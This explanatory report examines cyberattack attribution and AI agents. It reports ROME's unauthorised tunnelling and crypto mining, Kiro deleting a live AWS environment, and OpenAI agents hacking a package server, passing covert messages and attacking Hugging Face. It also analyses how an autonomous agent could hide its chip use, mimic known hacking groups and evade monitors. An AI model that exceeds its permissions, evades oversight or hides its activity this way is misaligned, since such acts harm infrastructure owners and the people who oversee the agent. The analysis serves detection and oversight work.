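Both could be partly right. ESET suggested that another group might have broken in and handed the targets to Sandworm, and it had seen such a handover in Ukraine in 2025. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) warns that hacking groups increasingly share access this way, which complicates attribution. But CERT Polska found the Static Tundra overlap both in the infrastructure the attackers used to break in and in the infrastructure they used to deploy the wiper and damage disks. A handover would explain this only if Sandworm had taken over the FSB's routers as well as the targets.

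In July 2026 governments agreed with CERT Polska. The UK and EU member states jointly attributed the attack to Centre 16 in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), attributes the sabotage of Polish heat-and-power plants to the same unit.

| Who | When | Group named | Stated confidence |
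|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | January 2026 | Sandworm (GRU) | Medium |
| Dragos | January 2026 | ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate |
| CERT Polska | 30 January 2026 | Static Tundra (FSB), from its infrastructure | No level given; undecided whether Sandworm took part |
| UK and EU | July 2026 | Centre 16 of the FSB | None given |

Neither government statement sets out its evidence or explains the traces that led ESET to Sandworm. In June, ESET's report on the period up to March 2026 still named Sandworm with moderate confidence, according to the Polish article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę*. The governments may have had secret intelligence that settled who was responsible, but outsiders can't check.

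The disagreement made little difference to the response. Western governments were ready to hold Russia responsible whichever agency had carried out the attack, and the sanctions they announced that day targeted GRU officers, among others. Centre 16 itself was not on the EU's new list, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*.

### Two contractors

At about seven o'clock on the same December morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at a smaller Polish heat-and-power plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the operator assumed one of their engineers had made a mistake. The operator told CERT Polska about the event for information only.

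CERT Polska knew what else was happening that day and treated the shutdown as a possible attack. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the investigation, which took more than three months. The attackers had used a wind farm's cellular router to enter the grid operator's private mobile network, where they found a controller at the plant that still had its factory password. Before leaving, they corrupted the controller's storage so thoroughly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Plant staff also deleted the logs on the turbine's controllers by resetting them to get them working again. They began this repair at about half past seven, and the attackers remained in the network until after ten.

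The operator's first explanation, about the contractor, failed only because the attackers had struck dozens of sites on one day. If they had shut down this plant in September and a wind farm in November, CERT Polska would have had much less reason to doubt it. CERT Polska might not even have heard about the shutdown, since the operator thought it was reporting an accident.

Fourteen years earlier, officials in Illinois had made the opposite mistake. In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield. Someone checking the control system's logs found that a user had logged in from a Russian internet address in June, and a state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump. The report leaked, and newspapers described an apparent first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility. The username beside the Russian address belonged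 to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had been on holiday in Russia with his family when the utility asked him to look at some data, and he told the magazine *Wired* that a single phone call to him would have cleared the matter up. Before the end of November, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security said they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

The Illinois officials knew that a pump had broken and that someone had logged in from Russia, and they assumed the two were connected. Any utility that searches six months of logs after a breakdown will probably find something odd, and a foreign address is weak evidence of who is responsible even when there really is an intruder. In Poland, the attackers sent some of their traffic through a server used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok, and ESET believes they had probably hijacked the server.

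### What an undirected AI would leave behind

An AI agent acting without orders would probably use public hacking tools, as human groups do, because they are free, work well and appear throughout the text that models learn from. The attackers of Poland's power grid used several, including Rubeus, which forges login credentials, and PsExec, which runs commands on remote computers. Such tools can make unrelated malware look related. Kaspersky found that two components of Olympic Destroyer shared a good deal of code with other malware only because they all contained the password-stealing tool Mimikatz. Shared code is still useful evidence, and analysts correctly used it to connect the WannaCry ransomware with Lazarus. But Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, cites Olympic Destroyer as an example of how shared code misleads analysts when they accept too low a degree of similarity.

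An agent's methods could also resemble those of a known group. Security companies publish detailed accounts of how Sandworm works, and a model might have read dozens of them. If it then needed to reach every computer on a network at once, it might well choose Group Policy for the same reason Sandworm does. An analyst would see one of Sandworm's habits even though no Russian officer was involved and the agent hadn't attempted a false flag. Deliberate forgery is possible too. Kaspersky has publicly explained how the Olympic attackers faked the header and what gave them away, so a capable agent could try to avoid their mistake by making the rest of the program match the faked header.

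AI-written code seems to reveal little about who used it. At the manufacturing company in Poland, the attackers ran a wiper script that CERT Polska calls LazyWiper. One function was in a different style from the rest, with nonsensical comments, and used a shortcut for overwriting files that was slower than overwriting them completely. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the script, which therefore "cannot be used in attribution". The investigators had evidence that an AI wrote the code but no reason to think one had run the attack, since people ask language models for code every day. Code from an AI agent acting without human direction could look much the same.

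The agent would have to rent, steal or hijack servers or routers to work through. The attackers' infrastructure was CERT Polska's best evidence because the Static Tundra group had used similar devices in a similar way before, and a new agent would have no such history. But it might break into poorly protected routers that a state group had already taken over, and investigators would then find that group's traces beside the agent's.

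Investigators would learn less from an AI's working hours than from a person's, because people have to sleep. Even in Poland the timing was ambiguous. At the large plant, most of the early snooping took place during business hours. At the smaller one, the attackers scanned the network on a Sunday and connected to three controllers on 25 December, an ordinary working day in Russia but also a day when a Polish plant would have few staff to notice. CERT Polska draws no conclusion about nationality from any of this. An AI agent could work around the clock, which would be suspicious, or keep to office hours to blend in.

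Motive could be the most misleading evidence. Russia has reasons to attack Polish power plants, and it would still have them if an AI had carried out the attack. ESET's point that no known group other than Sandworm had recently used wipers in the European Union is reasonable if the attacker is a known group. But it would implicate Sandworm just as strongly if the attacker were an AI that nobody had considered.

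Intelligence sources might do better. An AI agent acting on its own has no commanding officer whose phone could be tapped and no colleague who might defect. If a government had excellent sources inside the FSB and the GRU, and both agencies seemed as surprised as everyone else, that would be good evidence for another cause. But few governments have such sources, and without them, it's hard to tell whether no orders were given or the orders were well hidden. The model developer's records, where they exist, might be better evidence than anything a spy agency holds.

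### When there is no time to wait

The usual reply to cases like these is that early attributions are often wrong but later ones improve, and there is good reason to think so. Kaspersky exposed a forgery that had misled others, partly because it had access to an infected server. CERT Polska had records that ESET lacked, and it used the mobile operator's logs to help reconstruct the route into the second plant. In Illinois, federal investigators found in less than a month that there had been no attack.

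The corrections depended on evidence that a careful attacker might not have left. The wind farm's router kept some login records after the attackers reset it only because it ran an older version of its software. The improvement was also limited to telling apart human groups that analysts had followed for years. If the attacker were an AI agent that kept using one group's well-known tools and methods, extra months of comparing wipers and routers could even strengthen the mistaken case against that group.

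Public attribution is also slow compared with how long an attack might last. Poland and its allies took six and a half months to agree publicly that a Russian unit was responsible, and the Olympic charges took 32 months. The hypothetical campaign described at the beginning lasted eight months, and for much of that time nobody suspected an attack, so attribution would not have begun.

A utility can change its factory passwords, isolate its controllers and restore its backups without knowing who broke in, and most of CERT Polska's advice after the second Polish attack is of this kind. But sanctions and threats of retaliation require a named culprit. They might persuade the FSB to stop, but they would have no effect on an AI agent, and if Russia were innocent they could provoke a crisis between governments. Meanwhile the agent would still be running, and its developer might not keep the relevant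 records for 32 months.

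## Alibaba's ROME agent and what computing records can show

At least once, a developer has used its own records to correct a mistaken diagnosis. In or before 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba were building ROME, an AI agent for programming and other multi-step tasks, when a firewall caught suspicious traffic leaving their servers. They suspected a bad setting or an outside hacker, then found that the agent was responsible. *Let It Flow* (2025), their long technical paper on training the model, describes the incident in only a few paragraphs.

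### From firewall alerts to training logs

Developers train an agent like ROME through reinforcement learning. They set it a task in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The agent issues commands, reads the results and issues more until the attempt ends. Software then scores the attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME's developers had built a system that could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and record what the agent did in each.

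Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing many calculations. The researchers write that they "initially treated this as a conventional security incident", such as a misconfigured control on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

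Both guesses were sensible. Criminals had previously hijacked Alibaba's cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, and Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking attacks target Alibaba ECS instances* describes malware that tried to uninstall Alibaba's security software as soon as it got in.

But the violations kept returning, at irregular times and in several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic always coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the logs of those attempts that the agent had issued the commands that produced the traffic. The commands are much better evidence than the timing, because if thousands of sandboxes were running when an alert arrived, thousands of attempts would have coincided with it.

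The researchers report that the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. SSH is a standard way of controlling a computer remotely. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections will not stop a reverse tunnel, because the connection starts from the inside. The agent also used GPUs that the team had set aside for training to mine cryptocurrency. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work. The researchers say that no prompt asked for tunnelling or mining and that the tasks required neither.

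### What the account leaves out

The account includes no extract from the logs. The researchers don't say what task the agent was working on, which currency it mined, how many chips it used or whether the mining earned anything. They don't explain how the traffic got out, although elsewhere in the paper they describe a component that controls each sandbox's outgoing connections. They also don't say how long they believed their first explanation, so the correction could have taken hours or weeks.

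The model may not have been ROME. The researchers attribute the incident to reinforcement learning, but they describe it in the part of the paper about collecting training data. Some of that data came from stronger teacher models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. A commenter on the forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* pointed this out and suggested that a teacher model might have been responsible.

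The forum post claims that the agent decided money would help it finish its task. The researchers report no such reasoning. They call the events "instrumental side effects", which could mean that the agent was seeking resources or only that mining was a by-product of some other step. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a higher training score, but says the trigger is unclear.

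Another commenter quoted a follow-up, attributed to Alibaba, that gave a more mundane explanation. It said the model was auditing a server with abnormal processor use, departed from its instructions and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process. Miners often cause abnormal processor use, which would explain where the model got the idea. But this account fits poorly with the paper, in which the researchers complain that real mining took capacity away from training and exposed them to legal risk. The quoted passage also doesn't explain the tunnel.

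Other sceptics wondered whether an employee had been mining, whether an outsider had planted instructions in something the agent read, or whether the researchers had made the story up. One person ran the paper through an AI-text detector, which rated most of it as human writing but this passage as machine-written. Even if the detector was right about who drafted the passage, that is little evidence about whether the events happened. The logs could settle some of these doubts, because planted instructions would appear in the text the agent had read. The story is plausible, but its only source is the research team's own account. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

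Few people noticed it at first. The researchers posted the paper on 31 December 2025, and Axios covered the incident on 7 March 2026, more than nine weeks later.

### Why the researchers could correct themselves

If the account is accurate, the researchers could compare the firewall's alerts with the agent's records because one organisation held both. They did not need another company's cooperation or a court order to see the logs. They had also kept the records, and someone thought to check them.

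The usual response to cryptocurrency mining might have misled the team at Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud advises customers who suspect mining to look for unknown programs that use a lot of processing power and for suspicious network connections. If the infection comes back, it advises them to save their data and reset the system disk. This is good advice against ordinary malware, but the mining at Alibaba came from the model, so it could have returned with the next training run even after the team wiped the servers. If it had kept returning, the team might have concluded that it faced an unusually persistent hacker.

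It is harder to match alerts with an agent's records when they belong to different companies. Amir (2026), in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, reports that Tencent, another Chinese technology company, admitted that agents it was testing had tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days, or about ten times an hour, to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. Alibaba could count the attempts, but it could hardly have guessed their purpose, which would have been in Tencent's records.

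A water utility with a malfunctioning pump controller would be worse off than Alibaba was. It would have its own alerts, but it would not know which AI company to ask for logs, or whether any company had the relevant ones.

### Unexplained use and stolen accounts

An investigator who can't find an agent's logs could still look for the chips it runs on, because a large model needs specialised chips that somebody pays for.

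The ROME case gives little reason to expect that computing records alone would alert staff to a problem. According to the forum post, staff noticed odd figures for resource use, but the researchers say the firewall gave them their first sign. The agent had diverted GPUs that already belonged to a training job, so a list of which jobs held which GPUs would have shown nothing missing. The job might have run more slowly, but its speed varied anyway. The researchers explain that many GPUs stood partly idle while a few slow attempts finished.

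Mining is also easier to spot than most misuse because it produces traffic that a firewall can recognise. An agent that used the same idle chips to run more copies of itself would not need that traffic.

Bills for rented chips are another record. When a thief uses a stolen cloud account, the owner gets the bill, but Trend Micro warned that it may arrive only after the costs have mounted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor chips, reports that cloud companies' existing data and billing records already cover the main indicators regulators would need. But regulators mostly want to find large training runs. How noticeable a group of agents would be depends on how many chips they need.

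### How many chips 700 agents would need

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number of chips a group of agents needs is roughly:

chips = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip.

About 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If each agent generated 50 tokens a second, 700 would generate 35,000 tokens a second in total. A chip serving many agents at once might generate 1,000 tokens a second, so the agents would need 35 chips, or 0.0175 per cent of a cluster of 200,000.

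Both of those rates are assumptions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published measured rates for a large model in its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025). Over one day, an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips generated 168 billion tokens for its users, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. That average includes chips that only processed users' input. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second. At 21 tokens a second each, 700 agents would need 14 chips.

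Agents probably read far more than chatbot users send, because they go through files and command results at every step. DeepSeek's users sent about 3.6 tokens for each one they got back. Each of DeepSeek's chips read about 9,200 tokens a second, including text the system had already stored. At that rate, if agents read 100 tokens for every one they wrote, 700 of them would need about 160 chips for reading, plus 8 for writing.

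An agent needs enough chips to hold its model in memory. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H800 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so even a single agent would need at least nine. To reach the speeds it reported, DeepSeek spread the model over larger groups, with 32 chips for processing input and 144 for generating output.

| Assumptions for 700 agents | Chips | Share of 200,000 chips |
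|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second per agent, 1,000 per chip | 35 | 0.0175% |
| DeepSeek's averages: 21 per agent, 1,070 per chip | 14 | 0.007% |
| DeepSeek's rates, with 100 tokens read for each one written | 168 | 0.084% |
| One full DeepSeek reading and writing group | 176 | 0.088% |
| 50 per agent, but only 100 per chip | 350 | 0.175% |

The result varies by a factor of 25 between the lowest and highest rows, but it stays below 0.2 per cent. Ordinary changes in demand are larger. At its busiest, DeepSeek used about 410 more chips than its average for the day, which is more than any total in the table.

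The bill might not stand out either. DeepSeek valued a chip at $2 an hour, and at that price 35 chips cost $1,680 a day, or about $50,000 a month. A university department would notice that quickly, but it would add only 1 per cent to the bill of a company that spends $5 million a month on cloud computing.

The size of the cluster matters as much as the number of agents. In a laboratory with 100 chips, 35 missing ones would be obvious, so an agent could hide more easily in a large data centre.

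### Checking who rents the chips

Some researchers want cloud companies to verify who their customers are before renting them large numbers of chips, using know-your-customer checks like those required of banks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings for when the total approached a legal threshold. The company would not need to read the customer's data or code.

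The thresholds in such schemes are far above what 700 agents would use. California, for example, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, so 35 chips running at full speed would take about 90 years to reach the threshold.

A customer can also split its computing work among several companies or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that investigators could still detect a split training run if each data centre could identify the kind of work its machines were doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes up that argument and tests a way to classify each machine's work.

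An AI agent without a human owner would have no identity document to open an account with. It could steal an account or pay a person to open one, and either way the identity check would give investigators a human name. That name would be a useful lead, since a person paid to open the account might reveal who had paid them and how. But investigators who already suspected a criminal group could easily take the name as confirmation.

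### Telling training from other work

Most recent research on monitoring chips tries to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. During training, the chips repeatedly process some examples, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and update the weights. Inference needs only the first step. The repeated updates change the rhythm of a chip's activity, so an observer may be able to recognise them without seeing the data or code.

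*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests this by measuring the physical effects of a chip's work. A classifier first identifies whether the work is AI, then whether it is training or inference. It recognised ordinary training 94 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried to hide training from it by breaking up the weight updates, slowing the work down or mixing in decoy inference. One attempt surrounded short bursts of LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights, with inference. To catch training that the classifier had mistaken for inference, they added a rule that detects a characteristic dip in the signal, set to raise no false alarms on their recordings of other work. However, the classifier had been trained on examples of every model in these tests, so an unfamiliar model might be harder to classify.

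The method in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses sensors already built into the GPUs, so it needs no extra measuring equipment, and it does not slow the GPUs down. It extends work from 2019 that used similar readings to find covert cryptocurrency mining. A monitor of that kind might have caught the mining at Alibaba even without the firewall.

Other possible signs are less reliable or not yet ready to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers now train large models with low-precision numbers, although training once seemed to need more precise numbers than inference. The report also suggests checking whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, and estimates that this check could be ready within three years. Electricity use can reveal a large group of chips, and infrared cameras can find an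 undeclared data centre by its heat, but a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way as a training run.

However, a gradual attack on infrastructure would need little or no training. Its agents would read logs, write commands and wait, which requires only inference, and data centres run inference for customers all day.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to this problem because it aims to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. The researchers cut recordings of the electric current into five-second windows. They compare a classifier trained on labelled examples of model training with a detector built only from permitted work, without examples of model training, evasion attempts or non-AI work. The detector could in principle flag any departure from permitted work, including misuse nobody had anticipated. But an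 agent running on the declared model and chips would not be a departure, and the current might look much the same whether the agent was asked to sabotage a pump or repair one.

### What a developer could find on its own chips

A developer can compare its available chip-hours with the chip-hours its known jobs should have used. If the comparison is accurate to within 1 per cent, which may be optimistic given the idle time at Alibaba, the use of up to 2,000 chips in a cluster of 200,000 could go unexplained. At the rates assumed earlier, that is enough to run 40,000 agents.

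Mass copying would exceed that margin. A million agents would need 50,000 chips, a quarter of the cluster, and customers would notice the slowdown even if the people checking the computing records missed it. Training a new large model should also show up in the records. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, just above the margin, in about eight weeks. The same training would have taken nine years on 35 chips. Adjusting an existing model takes far less computing, so it could go unnoticed in the records, and a developer would have to rely on classifiers to find it.

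An agent with enough access might also alter the records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters that count clock cycles or similar measures of activity, and argues that hardware-backed reports would give more confidence that the figures came from those chips. Such meters would make it harder to hide a large operation, but a small one would still add little to the recorded activity.

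Ten agents working patiently for months would write about 500 tokens a second, half the output of one chip. They would need at least nine chips to hold a copy of a model like DeepSeek's, but none of their own if they used a stolen account on a service that was already running the model. The developer's chips would then be very slightly busier than usual, and a meter or classifier would be unlikely to detect the difference. But the requests would pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every command the agents wrote. To find the right records, it would need to know which time and machine to look up, as the ROME team did from Alibaba's firewall.

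## Two outages caused by AI agents: Amazon's Kiro and OpenAI's package server

The ROME team struggled mainly to find out that an agent was behind the alerts. Staff at Amazon and OpenAI had less trouble recognizing the agent's role when AI agents caused outages at Amazon in December 2025 and at OpenAI in July 2026. Amazon's engineers had started the agent themselves, and people later argued about whether to blame it. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the right source a week before their outage but let it continue.

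### Kiro and user error

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI coding agent, in July 2025. That December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let Kiro change a system that customers use, and a 13-hour interruption followed. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the system's working set-up. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* identifies the system as AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and places the outage in one region of mainland China.

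The newspaper published its story in February 2026, and Amazon rejected it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the event was brief and that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages involving AI*. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

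The *Financial Times* article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, gives more detail from both Amazon and its employees. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it does anything, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, which the engineers had not requested. One senior employee knew of a second outage and called the two "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the second outage did not affect a customer-facing service.

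Amazon's replies dispute how serious the outage was and what to call its cause, but they don't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The outage required both the agent's choice to delete it and permissions that allowed the deletion. Narrower permissions would have made the agent stop and ask. Without the agent, an engineer with the same permissions might still have deleted a live system, but probably not as a way of fixing it. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is therefore the weakest part of its reply, while its point about permissions is sound advice for preventing a repeat.

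The label affects what people fix. If the cause was user error, Amazon needs to tighten its permissions and can leave the product alone. If the agent's judgement was at fault, every customer who runs Kiro with wide permissions has the same problem. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the user-error explanation, though that explanation could still be correct.

The label also affects incident statistics. Under ENISA's categories, an outage like this could be recorded as human error, and someone who later searched the figures for AI incidents would not find it. Nobody has suggested that Kiro was sabotaging anything, but the case shows that an outage can be recorded as an ordinary mistake even when everyone involved knows that an AI agent took the decisive step.

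### OpenAI's package server

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made components they download from public sites. A sandbox without internet access can't reach those sites, so OpenAI ran a server inside its research network that fetched and stored packages for its AI agents. The server used Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog, and many agents shared one login for it. OpenAI meant this setup to keep agents off the internet, but it also gave agents in separate sandboxes a machine they could all reach.

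Most of what outsiders know about the server comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face through the server. There is little independent evidence about the earlier months. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that their remit did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

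| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | How they understood it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Nothing, as far as OpenAI records | – | Nothing |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Not recorded | Accounts conflict |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
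| 4 July | The server became unavailable | Not recorded | Recovery work continued into the next day |
| 5 July | Responders found an unauthorised user and altered settings | An administrator-level compromise | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | No new problem recorded | OpenAI believed it had fixed the fault | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time and attacked Artifactory to reach outside resources. The attack failed but left a file on the server. OpenAI does not mention any alert or any employee noticing. Its later review of its records found that an agent had first written a file of this kind there on 20 April.

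Four days after the failed attack, another agent needed a protein database file that its task did not include. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, said in August that the team "accidentally forgot to upload the file", according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026). The agent wrote a note on the server asking for the file. From 13 May, other agents came across notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had given them the login details, so they did not have to exploit any flaw. Anyone glancing at the server's logs would probably have seen authorised users saving files.

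### The team that saw it in May

By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, about two weeks after the first note, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.

It is not clear what they did about it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI disallowed the access after people detected it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes the opposite in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writing that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone more senior. OpenAI's technical report describes the sighting but no response, which is compatible with either account. If somebody did block the access, the block didn't last, because by 4 June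 agents were again sending requests to outside sites through Artifactory.

Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated job used the internet access to create files on Hugging Face's public site, with login tokens that strangers had left exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack.

The delay was harmful partly because many of these agents were in training, which reinforces whatever earns a high score. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned high scores by tampering with their surroundings. Such tampering became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the July attack. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That model had access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there.

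So by late June, part of the problem was probably in the model, as with the mining at Alibaba, and not only on the server.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan of a network to find which services respond. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also linked it to the use of Artifactory as an "improvised message board" and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

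By then, the agents had done more than OpenAI says the responders knew about. The previous evening, agents in an ExploitGym run had gained administrator rights on the server and created two administrator accounts. On 29 June, two days after the alert, agents first succeeded in running their own commands on the server.

OpenAI has not explained the on-call advice. The most likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and a model might run a scan in such a test. The same scan from an accounting program would have been far more alarming. In Wohlstetter's terms, the evaluation produced so much similar-looking noise that a real signal was easy to miss.

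That reason applies better to the scan than to the message board. OpenAI ran these agents in separate sandboxes, so a channel between them meant the separation had failed, whatever the test was for. But the phrase "improvised message board" comes from an account OpenAI wrote two months later. At the time, the responders may have thought only that agents were leaving odd files on a shared server. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI published essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and without it nobody outside the company can tell how much they understood.

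### An outage that nobody planned

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the server unavailable. The outage was a side effect of the agents working on their test tasks. There is no evidence that any of them was trying to take the server down, and they relied on it for their message board and their route to the internet.

OpenAI's later analysis supports this reading. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and some of those may be impossible. But these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents turned to one another mostly when they were stuck.

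An overloaded server is a common fault, and the staff could have just restarted it. They did better than the specialists at Petro Rabigh, who tested the tripped controller and returned it to service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and during the recovery responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised user, unauthorised storage areas, added software that could run commands, and changed settings, which together showed that someone or something had taken over the server with administrator privileges.

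The responders took the server offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The new server no longer gave new research jobs the shared login, and it blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

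At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon, they had a new message board on the rebuilt server and were storing messages in folder names instead of files.

The security blog flyingpenguin criticised OpenAI's response before the company published its full account. Its post *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole* objects that OpenAI discovered the intrusion through a service failure rather than monitoring, and then rebuilt the server while agents could still write to it. The second criticism holds up well, since the folder names were themselves a form of writing. The first is only half right, because monitoring had found the agents on 27 June. That makes OpenAI's handling look worse, since it had a warning a week before anything broke.

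Even so, the outage seems to have prompted people to examine the server closely. If the agents had used the server a little less, they would not have overloaded it, and the two administrator accounts might have stayed there for weeks. Triton's makers also revealed their attack by accidentally causing a shutdown. Victims of a gradual attack that caused no such accident would not get this kind of warning.

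### What OpenAI's investigators believed in early July

OpenAI first described the server incident publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Listeners got the impression that the company had discovered the message board in early July and deliberately closed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found the messages and shut the operation down. According to Willison's timeline, the company deleted the messages.

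Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, corrected this on X the same month. He wrote of 6 July that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", and that the "investigative thesis of that day" was "wildly different" from what the company had since learned.

Neither Stuckey's post nor OpenAI's technical report says what the thesis was, but the repairs give some indication. Responders revoked the agents' credentials, removed the login that research jobs shared, and blocked the flaw in Artifactory. Those steps would make sense if the responders thought test agents had exploited a weakness in one server and broken it through overuse. The steps would also make sense if the responders thought an outside hacker had got hold of the shared login, though revoking the agents' credentials suggests that they had the agents in mind. The responders apparently didn't suspect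 that agents in separate tests were pooling their discoveries, since closing one flaw would not have looked like a solution if they had.

"We" in Stuckey's post can't mean everyone at OpenAI, because a team had seen the board in May and responders had linked it to the scan in June. Three weeks after the post, OpenAI made the narrower claim that the board's existence, and the significance of agents communicating, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". That fits the rest of the evidence and may also explain the confusion in August. The rebuild put the old messages out of the agents' reach, whether or not the people doing it knew the messages were there.

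### A correct attribution and a failed warning

In the Triton and Olympic cases, people at first misidentified the cause or the culprit. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders identified the cause correctly, and apparently quickly. They knew that an AI agent had chosen the steps, which evaluation it belonged to and whose system it was. Investigators in Poland had no findings this definite, even after months of work.

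The warning still failed, because the leaders who could have acted on it never learned what the alert meant. The information got no further than a team in May and on-call staff in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

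Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful response needs five steps: staff notice the activity, trace it, understand what it means, report it, and act. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed in 0.8⁵ of cases, or about 33 per cent. Perfect tracing would raise that only to 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Better forensic tools are worth having, but in this example most attacks would still not get an effective response.

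Tracing an alert correctly may even have reassured people. Companies often hire testers to attack their own systems, and they normally and sensibly close any alarm that comes from such a test. "It's the evaluation" sounds like the same kind of answer. General Short made a comparable mistake in 1941, when he believed the warning he received but misjudged the danger.

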